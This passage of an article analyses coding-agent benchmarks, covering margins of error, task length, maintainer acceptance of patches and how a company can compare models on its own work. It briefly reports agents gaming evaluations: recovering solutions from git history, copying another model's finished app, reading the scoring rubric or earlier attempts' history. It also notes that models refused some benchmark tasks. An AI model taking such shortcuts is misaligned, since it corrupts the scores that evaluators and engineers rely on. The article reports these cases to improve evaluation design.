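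Steps are also not independent. A model that misreads the request at the start may do everything afterwards consistently and still fail. In *DeepSWE*, a talk about Datacurve's benchmark, Shi (2026) describes agents that leave out requirements; later steps may never reveal the omission. When errors cluster in certain tasks, the formula underestimates success. For example, a model that gets every step right on half the tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half averages 99% per step. If each task has 100 steps, the formula predicts that the model would finish 37% of them, but it would finish 57%.

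### How well models recover

There is little direct evidence on whether small models are worse at repairing their errors. *FC-SWE* (2026) gave a coding agent information about its first failure before it tried again. After training on such failures, the agent solved 41.7% of tasks at the first attempt and 52.8% within two, so it recovered 19.0% of the tasks it had first failed. A version trained without the failure information recovered 12.6%. With up to eleven attempts, the fully trained agent solved 70.7%, compared with 61.1% for the model before this training.

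Training can therefore improve recovery, and two models with similar first-attempt scores could differ in how well they recover. But these figures compare differently trained versions of an agent, not small models with frontier models. The agent also stopped as soon as it succeeded, so it needed a signal that its work was correct, which an engineer's own tests may not reliably provide.

In harness experiments by Fan and colleagues, the small open-weight model Nemotron-3 30B kept calling file tools that its harness no longer had, while the largest Nemotron model used bash commands instead. The example is suggestive, but the situation was unusual and also tested how well the models adapt to unfamiliar tools.

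### DeepSWE

DeepSWE tests longer work. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks across 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and did not submit the solutions to the projects, so models can't have learned the solutions from the projects' histories. Agents have no internet access, and the hidden tests check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. For the public leaderboard, each model attempts every task four times in the mini-SWE-agent harness. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, while infrastructure errors don't count.

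Version 1.1 appeared in June 2026. It grades the submitted code in a clean environment and drops some unreliable tests, and the release note from DeepSWE (2026) reports that pass rates and the order of models stayed close to those of the first version. These are some later scores, mostly from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, with the two small models' scores from Qwen:

| Model | Kind | Score | Tester, 2026 | Harness |
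|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | frontier | 79.0% | Meta, October | not stated |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | large open-weight | 75.5% | Moonshot, October | Claude Code |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | frontier | 74.3% | Anthropic, November | not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | frontier | 74.1% | Datacurve, September | mini-SWE-agent |
| Kimi K3 | large open-weight | 68.5% | Datacurve, September | mini-SWE-agent |
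| Qwen3.8-27B | small open-weight | 42.2% | Alibaba, August | Claude Code |
| Qwen3.6-27B | small open-weight | 13.3% | Alibaba, August | Claude Code |

A score near 75% over four runs of 113 tasks has a margin of error of about ±6 points if half the single-run variance comes from the choice of tasks, as Wang found on many other benchmarks. So the first four models are too close to rank, but Qwen3.8-27B is 26 points behind Kimi K3 and 33 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. On this benchmark, the best large open-weight models are about level with the frontier, and the small ones are far behind both.

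A benchmark that separates models well can still be a poor guide for a particular engineer. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* compares two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, task by task on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did better on 22, and they tied on 34. Two equally good models would split the 79 untied tasks that unevenly only about once in 10,000 times. But only four of those 79 tasks were in Rust, the only language among them for which Luu often uses coding agents, and only one of the four vaguely resembled anything Luu had worked on in the past year.

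### The same models on shorter and longer tasks

Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied at 59% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but Sonnet 4.6 scored about 19 points higher on DeepSWE. Its score of 32% comes from Datacurve's May 2026 results, which The Machine Herald (2026) reproduces, while the Qwen3.6-27B score comes from Alibaba. If Alibaba made a single run and the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

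The two scores come from different versions of DeepSWE and from different testers, who may also have used different harnesses. But the new version changed scores little overall, and on SWE-bench Verified, the small Qwen models that Liu and Han tested each scored less than 2 points apart in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. These differences would need a much larger effect on DeepSWE to produce the 19-point gap.

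The result depends on which models are compared, as other pairs show. The table below gives the first model's lead over the second in each pair, based on two Qwen model cards. Qwen3.8-Max is a large open-weight model.

| Pair | Lead on SWE-Bench Pro | Lead on DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B over Qwen3.6-27B | 8.2 points | 28.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol over Qwen3.8-27B | 2.9 points | 30.8 points |
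| Claude Opus 4.8 over Qwen3.8-27B | 7.5 points | 16.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 over Qwen3.8-Max | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |

The small models fall further behind on DeepSWE, while Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max stay about level. The first row is the best-controlled comparison, because Alibaba tested both models in the same harness with the same settings. In the middle two rows, the frontier models' scores come from a different table, and Alibaba corrected some faulty SWE-Bench Pro tasks before testing its small models.

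Task length is only one possible reason for the wider gaps on DeepSWE. DeepSWE also has fewer grading errors, according to Datacurve's own audit, and grading errors shrink measured gaps. If SWE-Bench Pro shrinks gaps to 68% of their true size, as Datacurve's error rates imply, the 8.2-point lead there would be about 12 points without the errors, still far less than the 29 points on DeepSWE. Training may explain some of the rest. DeepSWE came out after Qwen3.6-27B and before Qwen3.8-27B, so Alibaba had a chance to train the newer model on similar work.

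A frontier model can still score lower than an open-weight model on long tasks. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10%, while Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 24%. The error bars were only ±3 and ±4 points, though they cover only run-to-run noise.

### Jobs that take many hours

Some benchmarks now include jobs that would take an engineer weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a set of 34 tasks from September 2026, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the programming language Zig and training a model to forecast the weather. Every model attempts each task five times in the benchmark's own harness, at the model's highest reasoning effort. Each attempt can last up to 20 hours and gets a score from 0 to 100%.

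Qwen published FrontierSWE scores, apparently from the version before September, of 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, 73.5 for Qwen3.8-Max, 70.0 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7 for Qwen3.7-Max, the predecessor of Qwen3.8-Max. A large open-weight model can therefore match a slightly older frontier model even on very long work, but these scores are not evidence of how a model with 27 billion parameters would perform.

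Such long attempts cost so much to run that the number of tasks stays low, so chance can again distort the results. If a model's average score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, its overall score on 34 tasks has a margin of error of about ±10 points, however many times each task is repeated. Qwen3.8-Max's 3.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 would be well within that margin.

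*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks. An average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens, the longest used 877.4 million, and five runs of the whole benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars. *SWE-Marathon* warns that one or two runs can't distinguish small differences between systems. In a single run, one model would have to lead by at least six tasks, or 30 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant on an exact McNemar test. A benchmark of long tasks is therefore useful mainly for finding large gaps.

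### Benchmarks made harder for the frontier

As frontier models improve, maintainers remove tasks that have become too easy. In Terminal-Bench, a task counts as saturated when every model in the latest generation, including each company's cheaper ones, solves it five times out of five. The maintainers removed eight tasks in version 4.0, but only two because they were saturated. They removed the other six because models refused them, solutions were public, or quality or compatibility problems remained unresolved. They also repaired 19 tasks.

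Removing two tasks that both models solve hardly changes the gap between the models' scores. In a set of 74 tasks, the size of version 3.0 at its first release, it would widen a 30-point gap to 30.8 points.

Removing saturated tasks can discard information that is useful for comparing a small model with frontier models. A task that all the latest frontier models solve no longer helps to rank them, but a model with 27 billion parameters might still fail it. Removing many such tasks would push the small model's score towards the bottom of the scale.

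Version 4.0 may already be close to that point for small models. Claude Sonnet 5, which nearly tied with Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scored only 10.3% on version 4.0, partly because of time and output limits. Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 points higher, but all the models that score below Sonnet 5 must fall within a range of about ten points.

A score of zero gives even less information. The Machine Herald reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper closed model, scores 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but completed none of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 out of 113 is 0 to 3.2%. A much weaker model would also score zero and appear tied with Haiku. Partial credit, as in FrontierSWE, helps because it can distinguish a half-finished task from one where the model achieved nothing.

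### Percentage points and log-odds

Because of ceilings and floors, a gap of 5 points means different things at different levels. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while a rise from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. Log-odds take this into account:

log-odds(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The first rise multiplies the odds of success by 1.2 and the second by 6.3. The logarithm of each of these factors is the difference in log-odds.

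The choice of scale can change where a gap looks largest. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports scores for the frontier model Claude Opus 4.8 and the large open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on three overlapping sets of tasks, of which Diamond is the hardest:

| Task set | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 points | 3.9 |
| Main | 34.3% | 16% | 18.3 points | 2.7 |
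| Extended | 51.8% | 37% | 14.8 points | 1.8 |

The hardest tasks show the smallest gap in percentage points but the largest odds ratio. These scores come from a grading rubric and are not simple pass rates, so converting them to odds only rescales them.

Item response models, such as the one behind CAISI's estimates, also account for each task's difficulty. In the simplest kind, the Rasch model, an AI model's log-odds of success on a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty. When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so their log-odds differ by the same amount on every task.

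A benchmark can hide a gap even when scores are near 50%. Suppose model A's odds of success are about 2.7 times model B's on every task, a difference of one unit of log-odds. If B has a 50% chance on each task, A has a 73% chance, and the gap is 23 points. Now suppose half the tasks are so easy that B solves 99.3% of them, and the other half are so hard that B solves 0.7%. B still averages 50%, but A averages only 50.8%. The difference in ability is the same as before, but the scores are close because both models solve almost all of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

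Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* fits a Rasch model to 36,289 results from 68 systems on the benchmark's 113 tasks. The model predicted results left out of the fitting fairly well, with an AUC of 0.845, which means it gave a success a higher predicted chance than a failure about 85% of the time. But those results came from the same systems and tasks as the fitting data, so this doesn't show how well the estimates would predict results on other kinds of work.

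The Rasch model assumes that a single ability determines success on every task, and that all tasks distinguish equally well between strong and weak models. Small models may not fit the first assumption. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that smaller models are more erratic, with moderate success on some codebases and almost none on others. If a small model is good at Python libraries and poor at everything else, a single ability score can't predict its results on both.

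The Qwen scores also fit this assumption badly. Qwen3.8-27B's odds of success are 1.4 times those of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-Bench Pro and 4.8 times on DeepSWE. A wider spread of difficulty in SWE-Bench Pro could cause part of the difference between these ratios, as in the example above, but checking that would require results for individual tasks. If the difference is real, a single ability score would overstate the newer model's advantage on short issues and understate it on long tasks.

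## From passing tests to accepted work

Nearly all the scores discussed so far count an attempt as a success when hidden tests pass. In a company or an open-source project, someone also has to read the change and agree to merge it, which means adding it to the shared codebase. The share of tasks that end in accepted work is therefore a product of two numbers:

accepted share = share that passes × share of passing patches that a reviewer accepts

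Suppose two models both pass the tests on 59% of tasks. If reviewers accept 60% of one model's passing patches and 40% of the other's, the models produce acceptable work on 35.4% and 23.6% of tasks, a gap of 11.8 points that doesn't appear in their test scores.

### What hidden tests leave out

Benchmark tasks usually have much clearer requirements than an engineer's tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a prompt from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that requests a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt gives the new module's name, the one algorithm it must cover, the version of NetworkX the tests will compare it with, and the size of the test graphs. It also requires the module to be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original and lists features the model can leave out.

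A billing task in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) is closer to a request from a colleague. Billing reopens on Monday, and every invoice is missing tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service refuses an address, the program must report this and still issue the invoice. The prompt includes no file or function names, so the model has to find out how the existing code represents these cases.

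Hidden tests are unfair if reasonable people could read the request in different ways, so benchmark builders have good reason to prefer clear tasks. Scale Labs notes that builders often remove ambiguous or underspecified issues, perhaps for this reason. An engineer can't remove such issues and often has to ask what the requester meant.

Reviewers also consider things that have little to do with whether the program works today, such as whether a change reuses the project's existing helper functions and follows its conventions for naming and error handling. They usually expect a change to include its own tests, but a SWE-bench attempt can succeed without adding any. Reviewers also send work back with comments for the author to revise, while in most benchmarks the first submission is final.

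### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

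The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all frontier models when they came out. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as in a real review, and METR did not tell them where a patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

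METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 32 (68%). On average, though, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to a mergeable change, so many of the rejections probably concerned final details on which reviewers differ. METR divided every acceptance rate by this 68% baseline, so a model whose patches reviewers accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

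On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, but maintainers accepted their patches on about 21%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. Adjusting for the reviewers' strictness towards human work raises the acceptance rate to about 31% and narrows the gap, by METR's estimate, to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

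That standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the baseline. With 32 acceptances out of 47, the 95% Wilson interval for the human acceptance rate runs from 54% to 80%, which would give adjusted gaps of about 17 to 30 points. The estimate is therefore less precise than the standard error implies, but the gap is large across this range.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches support this assumption, since they included an acceptable patch for only one of 27 issues. But with so few issues, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that share reaches 19%. If maintainers would accept 19% of all failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink to about 13 points. This possibility matters because later audits of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that fail correct work.

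#### Why maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the reported fault or contained bugs, and others because they broke unrelated code. Tests with low coverage can miss these failures. Maintainers also rejected patches that worked but had poor code quality, such as those that were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in accepted patches, but many of its attempts had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Neither a test score nor an acceptance rate shows that progress on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

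Even frontier models with nearly equal test scores can differ in ways that reviewers notice. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models.

#### No chance to revise

The agents submitted each patch once and never received the reviewer's comments. A human contributor would usually get comments and revise the patch, so METR warns against reading the result as a comparison between AI and people under equal conditions. METR also does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because better prompts might have solved many of the problems with quality and project standards.

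Letting models revise their patches could narrow or widen the gap between them. Suppose reviewers initially accept 50% of one model's patches and 35% of another's. If both models repair 60% of their rejected patches after reading the comments, the totals rise to 80% and 74%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6. If the weaker model repairs only 30%, its total is 54.5% and the gap grows to 25.5 points. A small model could gain a lot from review if it follows detailed instructions well, but if it repeats its mistakes, it would mostly use up the reviewer's time.

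Other conditions also differed from normal work. Some helped the models, as METR removed leftover debugging files and told reviewers to ignore missing tests. Others may have counted against them, because reviewers lacked the automatic checks that projects normally run on each change and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers one harness, three projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR treats benchmarks as useful evidence and objects only to reading a score of 60% as the ability to resolve 60% of real issues.

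The study also suggested that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence. The difference is smaller and no longer close to significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

The study included no small open-weight models, so its results show that passing tests overstated acceptance for these frontier models, but not whether the overstatement is larger for a model with 27 billion parameters. The gap in accepted work would be wider than the test scores suggest if small models' passing patches were of lower quality than frontier models'. With patches of equal quality, review would lower both models' totals but leave models with equal test scores tied.

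### Grading for mergeability

Reviews by maintainers are slow and expensive, and two maintainers may disagree about the same patch. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, replaces live review with criteria that maintainers write in advance. For the first version, more than 20 developers built 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and Cognition says they spent over 40 hours on each task. The model gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style.

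Several kinds of check then stand in for a reviewer:

| What the reviewer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change works | Hidden tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names the agent chose |
| Nothing else breaks | The project's own build, style and test commands must run without errors |
| The new tests are useful | The agent's tests must fail on the original code |
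| The change stays within its scope | Limits on which files the patch touches and how much it changes |
| The code is readable and fits the project | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Running the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code identifies the ones that cannot detect the fault, because they pass. Adapting the hidden tests keeps them from rejecting a correct patch just because a function's name differs from the one in the tests.

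Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. If xᵢ is 1 when a patch meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, then

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ otherwise

A patch that meets every blocker and earns 8 of 10 weighted points scores 80%, while one that earns 9 points but misses one blocker scores zero.

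One task shows how strict this can be. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` for a C++ project and use it wherever the program prints a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the standard error stream. The output is identical because the function currently writes to the same stream. But if a developer later sends warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch fails even though it does what the user wants today.

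Some reviewers would surely accept that patch. METR's maintainers disagreed with their projects' past decisions on about a third of human patches. FrontierCode applies one maintainer's judgement, set in advance, to every model. This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the subjectivity, so a score of zero can still reflect a preference that another team wouldn't share.

#### FrontierCode 2.0

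The October 2026 version has tasks from 55% more repositories and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that a careful engineer would infer from the code. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of a program, for example, and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Cognition published these scores on both versions, with each model at its best reasoning effort:

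| Model | Kind | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | frontier | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | frontier | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | frontier | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | frontier | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | frontier | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 | Cognition's own, built on Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
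| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | large open-weight | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | large open-weight | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

Anthropic released a stronger model soon afterwards, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on version 2.0.

Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grows from 10 points to 28 in version 2.0. Lower scores alone don't explain this, since the ratio of their odds of success also rises, from 1.5 to 3.9 if the scores are treated like pass rates. Version 2.0 mostly separates the two best models from all the others, whether open or closed. Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7 grows from 7 points to 17, while Muse Wonder's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grows only from 3 points to 5. These comparisons weaken the conclusion that open-weight models write code that works but that nobody would merge.

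Longer tasks, as well as stricter review standards, may have widened the gap. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition could separate the two effects by reporting how often each model passes the behavioural tests and how often it also meets the quality criteria.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes runs in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Cognition's Devin, which further complicates comparison. Reporting only the best of several effort settings also slightly inflates scores, although averaging five runs per setting limits the effect.

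Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Devin, a coding agent, and trains its own model, SWE-2. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Cognition's head of research, one of FrontierCode's creators, has tested nearly every Claude model in Devin. Cognition advertised in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that SWE-2 came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1. A month later it published version 2.0, on which SWE-2 gets barely half the leader's score, so there is no obvious sign that Cognition designed the new version to favor its own model. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, which Cognition keeps private to prevent contamination.

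Kimi K3, the weakest model in the table, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as Qwen3.8-27B, so its result can't be used to predict a small model's. But Kimi K3 does show that a model can come close to the frontier on DeepSWE and still fall far behind on another coding benchmark.

### Tests on company code

Large open-weight models do better on a benchmark that the data company Databricks built from its own code (*Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark*, published 8 July 2026). The codebase has millions of lines in more than ten programming languages, and outside models are unlikely to have trained on it.

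*Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, uses tasks drawn from recent changes that Databricks engineers wrote themselves. The team rewrote each description to state the goal and constraints without giving away the solution, held back the relevant tests, and checked every task by hand. Agents ran in Claude Code, Codex or a simpler harness called Pi. Early scores looked too good, and the team found in the logs that agents could recover the real solution from the repository's history, so they cut off access to it.

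Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 81%. The large open-weight model GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Opus 4.8 and cost about a third less per task. Developers who had tried GLM 5.2 in their daily work also gave positive feedback, and Gaba and colleagues concluded that many of them could use it as their everyday model.

This tie is stronger evidence that the two models are equal if they were tested on more tasks, but Gaba and colleagues do not state how many there were. If there were 100 tasks, with one attempt each, and the models got different results on 15% of them, the margin of error for the difference between their scores would be about ±8 points. Databricks sells software for routing requests between models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should use a mix of them.

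The choice of tasks probably also makes the models' results more alike. Databricks chose self-contained changes with good tests and made the descriptions clear. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 at porting whole programs. Both results could hold if GLM-5.2 keeps up on self-contained changes but not on larger ones, though the harnesses and budgets also differed. The Databricks code is private, but the grading still depends on tests, and nobody asked the company's engineers whether they would merge the patches.

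#### Ten tasks and 640 attempts

Real-SWE uses code that Specific Labs licensed from several companies. Its tasks can span code, infrastructure and business tools such as Slack or an invoicing service. Eight pairs of model and harness each made eight attempts at ten tasks, for 640 attempts in total:

| Model | Kind | Harness | Successes out of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
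| GPT-6 Astra | closed | Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | closed | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | large open-weight | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | closed | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | large open-weight | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

Despite the 640 attempts, each score describes only ten tasks. Fable 5.1 leads GLM 5.3 by eight successes. A single task that Fable 5.1 solved every time and GLM 5.3 never solved would produce that entire lead. If Specific Labs had licensed a different codebase for that task, the two models might have tied.

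The variance formula for repeated runs shows how little the extra attempts help. Let n be the number of tasks, K the number of attempts at each, and ρ the share of single-attempt variance that comes from differences between tasks. The attempts then carry as much information as this number of independent tasks with one attempt each:

effective sample = nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, as Wang found on many benchmarks, Real-SWE's 80 attempts per model are worth about 18 independent tasks. Even an unlimited number of attempts would be worth only n/ρ, or 20. At Fable 5.1's score, the margins of error are roughly these:

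| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 attempt each | ±30 points |
| 10 tasks, 8 attempts each | ±23 points |
| 10 tasks, unlimited attempts | ±21 points |
| 80 tasks, 1 attempt each | ±11 points |

Repeating a task still helps measure how consistently a model solves it, and it costs less than licensing and preparing another task. But it can't show how the model would do on a different company's code. Even on these ten tasks alone, run-to-run noise gives the difference between Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 a margin of about ±10 points, which is as large as the difference itself.

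Google's benchmark for Android development has the same limit, even with a larger set of 30 tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.0%, with an interval from 13.3% to 42.0%, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*. SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set is much larger, with 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups, according to Scale AI. One attempt at each task would give a margin of about ±6 points for a model scoring at Fable 5.1's level, before any correction for tasks that share a codebase.

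### A small model on an engineer's own job

None of these studies of merging and company code reports a result for a small open-weight model. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) does, but it covers only one job and one run per model. An engineer had each model build a chat application with the Ruby library RubyLLM, test it by running it, and then review its own work. The engineer scored the results out of 100.

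Claude Fable 5 scored 96 and the large open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 95. Qwen3.8-27B, running on the engineer's own graphics card, scored 51. It used the library correctly and wrote a safe calculator. The small models the engineer had tried earlier could not be relied on to do this. But replies did not appear until the user refreshed the page. The model used a database layer that the instructions ruled out, wrote no tests, and left out the files needed to package the application. An engineer reading the core code might have thought the job was nearly finished, but much of the work needed to release the application remained.

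This is close to the difference that many engineers describe, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Qwen 3.7 Max is a much stronger model than its score suggests. It also got 51, because it misused one library function, and its successor got 92. A single mistake can lower a score on this test by dozens of points. The small model's set-up also affected its result. An unquantised copy did not fit in the graphics card's 32 gigabytes of memory. With a context window of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, the model ran out of room before writing any of the application, and it finished only with 176,000.

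The engineer also had to discard the small model's first run because the model had found another model's finished application in the same folder, opened it sixteen times and copied parts of it. That run would have scored about 75 points. The problem was not limited to small models, since Gemini 3.7 Flash, a closed model, read the scoring rubric and earlier results during its first attempt.

Qwen3.8-27B's review of its own work was much better than the work. It found all the main faults and gave the file and line for each, earning 14 of 15 points for honesty. AkitaOnRails rejects local models for autonomous coding, but this result suggests that an engineer could use the model in a more limited way, by having it list the faults in its work and then repair them one at a time. The test ended with the review, so it did not show whether the model could make the repairs.

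Databricks' experience gives some indirect support for using weaker models on bounded work. About a quarter of its engineers' requests to coding agents were simple, such as changing a configuration or turning on a feature, and Gaba and colleagues found that cheaper models handled common tasks well. They decided to send more of this work to models in the class of Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen3.6-27B's published score on SWE-bench Verified is slightly above the one CAISI measured for GPT-5.4 mini, so a small open-weight model might handle such requests equally well. But this inference again relies on test scores to predict usefulness, and the two scores come from different testers and harnesses.

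Close supervision also takes time, and a good benchmark score does not guarantee that a model will save more time than it takes to supervise. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models then solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Today's small models score higher and may well be more helpful. Whether they save an engineer time depends on how quickly the engineer can check their work and how often it needs revision, and the benchmark does not measure either.

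## Designing a comparison for one's own work

A company can find out whether a model would save time by testing it on the company's own coding jobs. In an invented example, a company with 60 engineers sells scheduling software to clinics. The engineers give a frontier model about 2,100 coding jobs a month, split about equally among routine changes (such as adding a setting), bug fixes and new features, and they review every patch. The company wants to know whether a small open-weight model running on a company workstation could take over some of this work.

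### What the company has to decide

The company needs to choose a system, so it tests each model with the harness and settings it would use in daily work. The frontier model runs in its developer's harness, and the small model runs in an open-source harness that an engineer has adapted to it. If the small model loses, the company won't know how much of the gap came from the harness, but it can still make its decision. To find out which model is better, it would run both in the same harness with the same limits.

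The company also tests the small model as it would run it, using a 4-bit file on the workstation, a context window that fits in memory, and the usual number of simultaneous jobs. The developer's full-precision service could produce better results than this setup would.

The decision depends on what each usable change costs:

cost per accepted change = (model cost + review cost) / acceptance rate

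The cost of an accepted change is the cost of one attempt and its review, divided by the acceptance rate to account for rejected attempts. An attempt costs $2 with the frontier model and $0.20 with the small one, including electricity and a share of the workstation's price. Each review takes an engineer ten minutes, which costs $15. According to the company's records, reviewers accept 80% of the frontier model's patches, so an accepted change costs $17/0.8, or $21.25. The small model matches that cost if reviewers accept 15.20/21.25, or about 71.5%, of its patches.

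The small model can therefore be up to 8.5 points worse and still be worth using, so 8.5 points is the smallest difference that would change the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends writing this number down before any results arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

The same formula gives an upper limit on what the company can gain. If reviewers accepted 80% of the small model's patches too, an accepted change would cost $19.00, which saves $2.25 per change, or about $3,800 a month. A test that costs several thousand dollars is reasonable for this company, but a team of five would save only about $300 a month and should probably run a much simpler test.

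### Choosing the tasks

The company randomly draws 25 jobs of each type from those it finished in the past three months, after both models' training had ended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, which works well for improving one agent. It would be unfair here because the company's known failures are mostly the frontier model's, so a test built from them would make that model look worse than it is.

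For each task, an engineer restores the code to its state before the change and checks that the change the company merged passes the tests, which shows that the task can be solved. Anthropic also advises using tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The company comparing the models drops tasks that fail this standard but keeps the original wording of the rest, even when it is vague, because working out what a colleague meant is part of an engineer's job.

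Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the code without its later history. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

Ten additional jobs serve as a trial run to find faults in the set-up, which can greatly affect scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, and then 95% after Anthropic fixed errors in the grading and tasks and used a less restrictive harness. In the invented company's trial run, an engineer finds in the logs that the small model's tool calls sometimes reach the harness as ordinary text, and repairs the parser before the real test begins.

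### Rules, order and blind review

Before the first real attempt, the company writes down the number of attempts, the time limits and which infrastructure errors justify repeating an attempt. It also sets a decision rule based on the 90% interval for the difference in acceptance rates. If the small model trails by less than 8.5 points across the whole interval, the company uses it for that type of job. If it trails by more than 8.5 points across the whole interval, the company keeps using the frontier model. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

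*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* shows why a team shouldn't stop at the first promising result. In one run of five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it was 0.300 ahead on a single task. Over three runs of each configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

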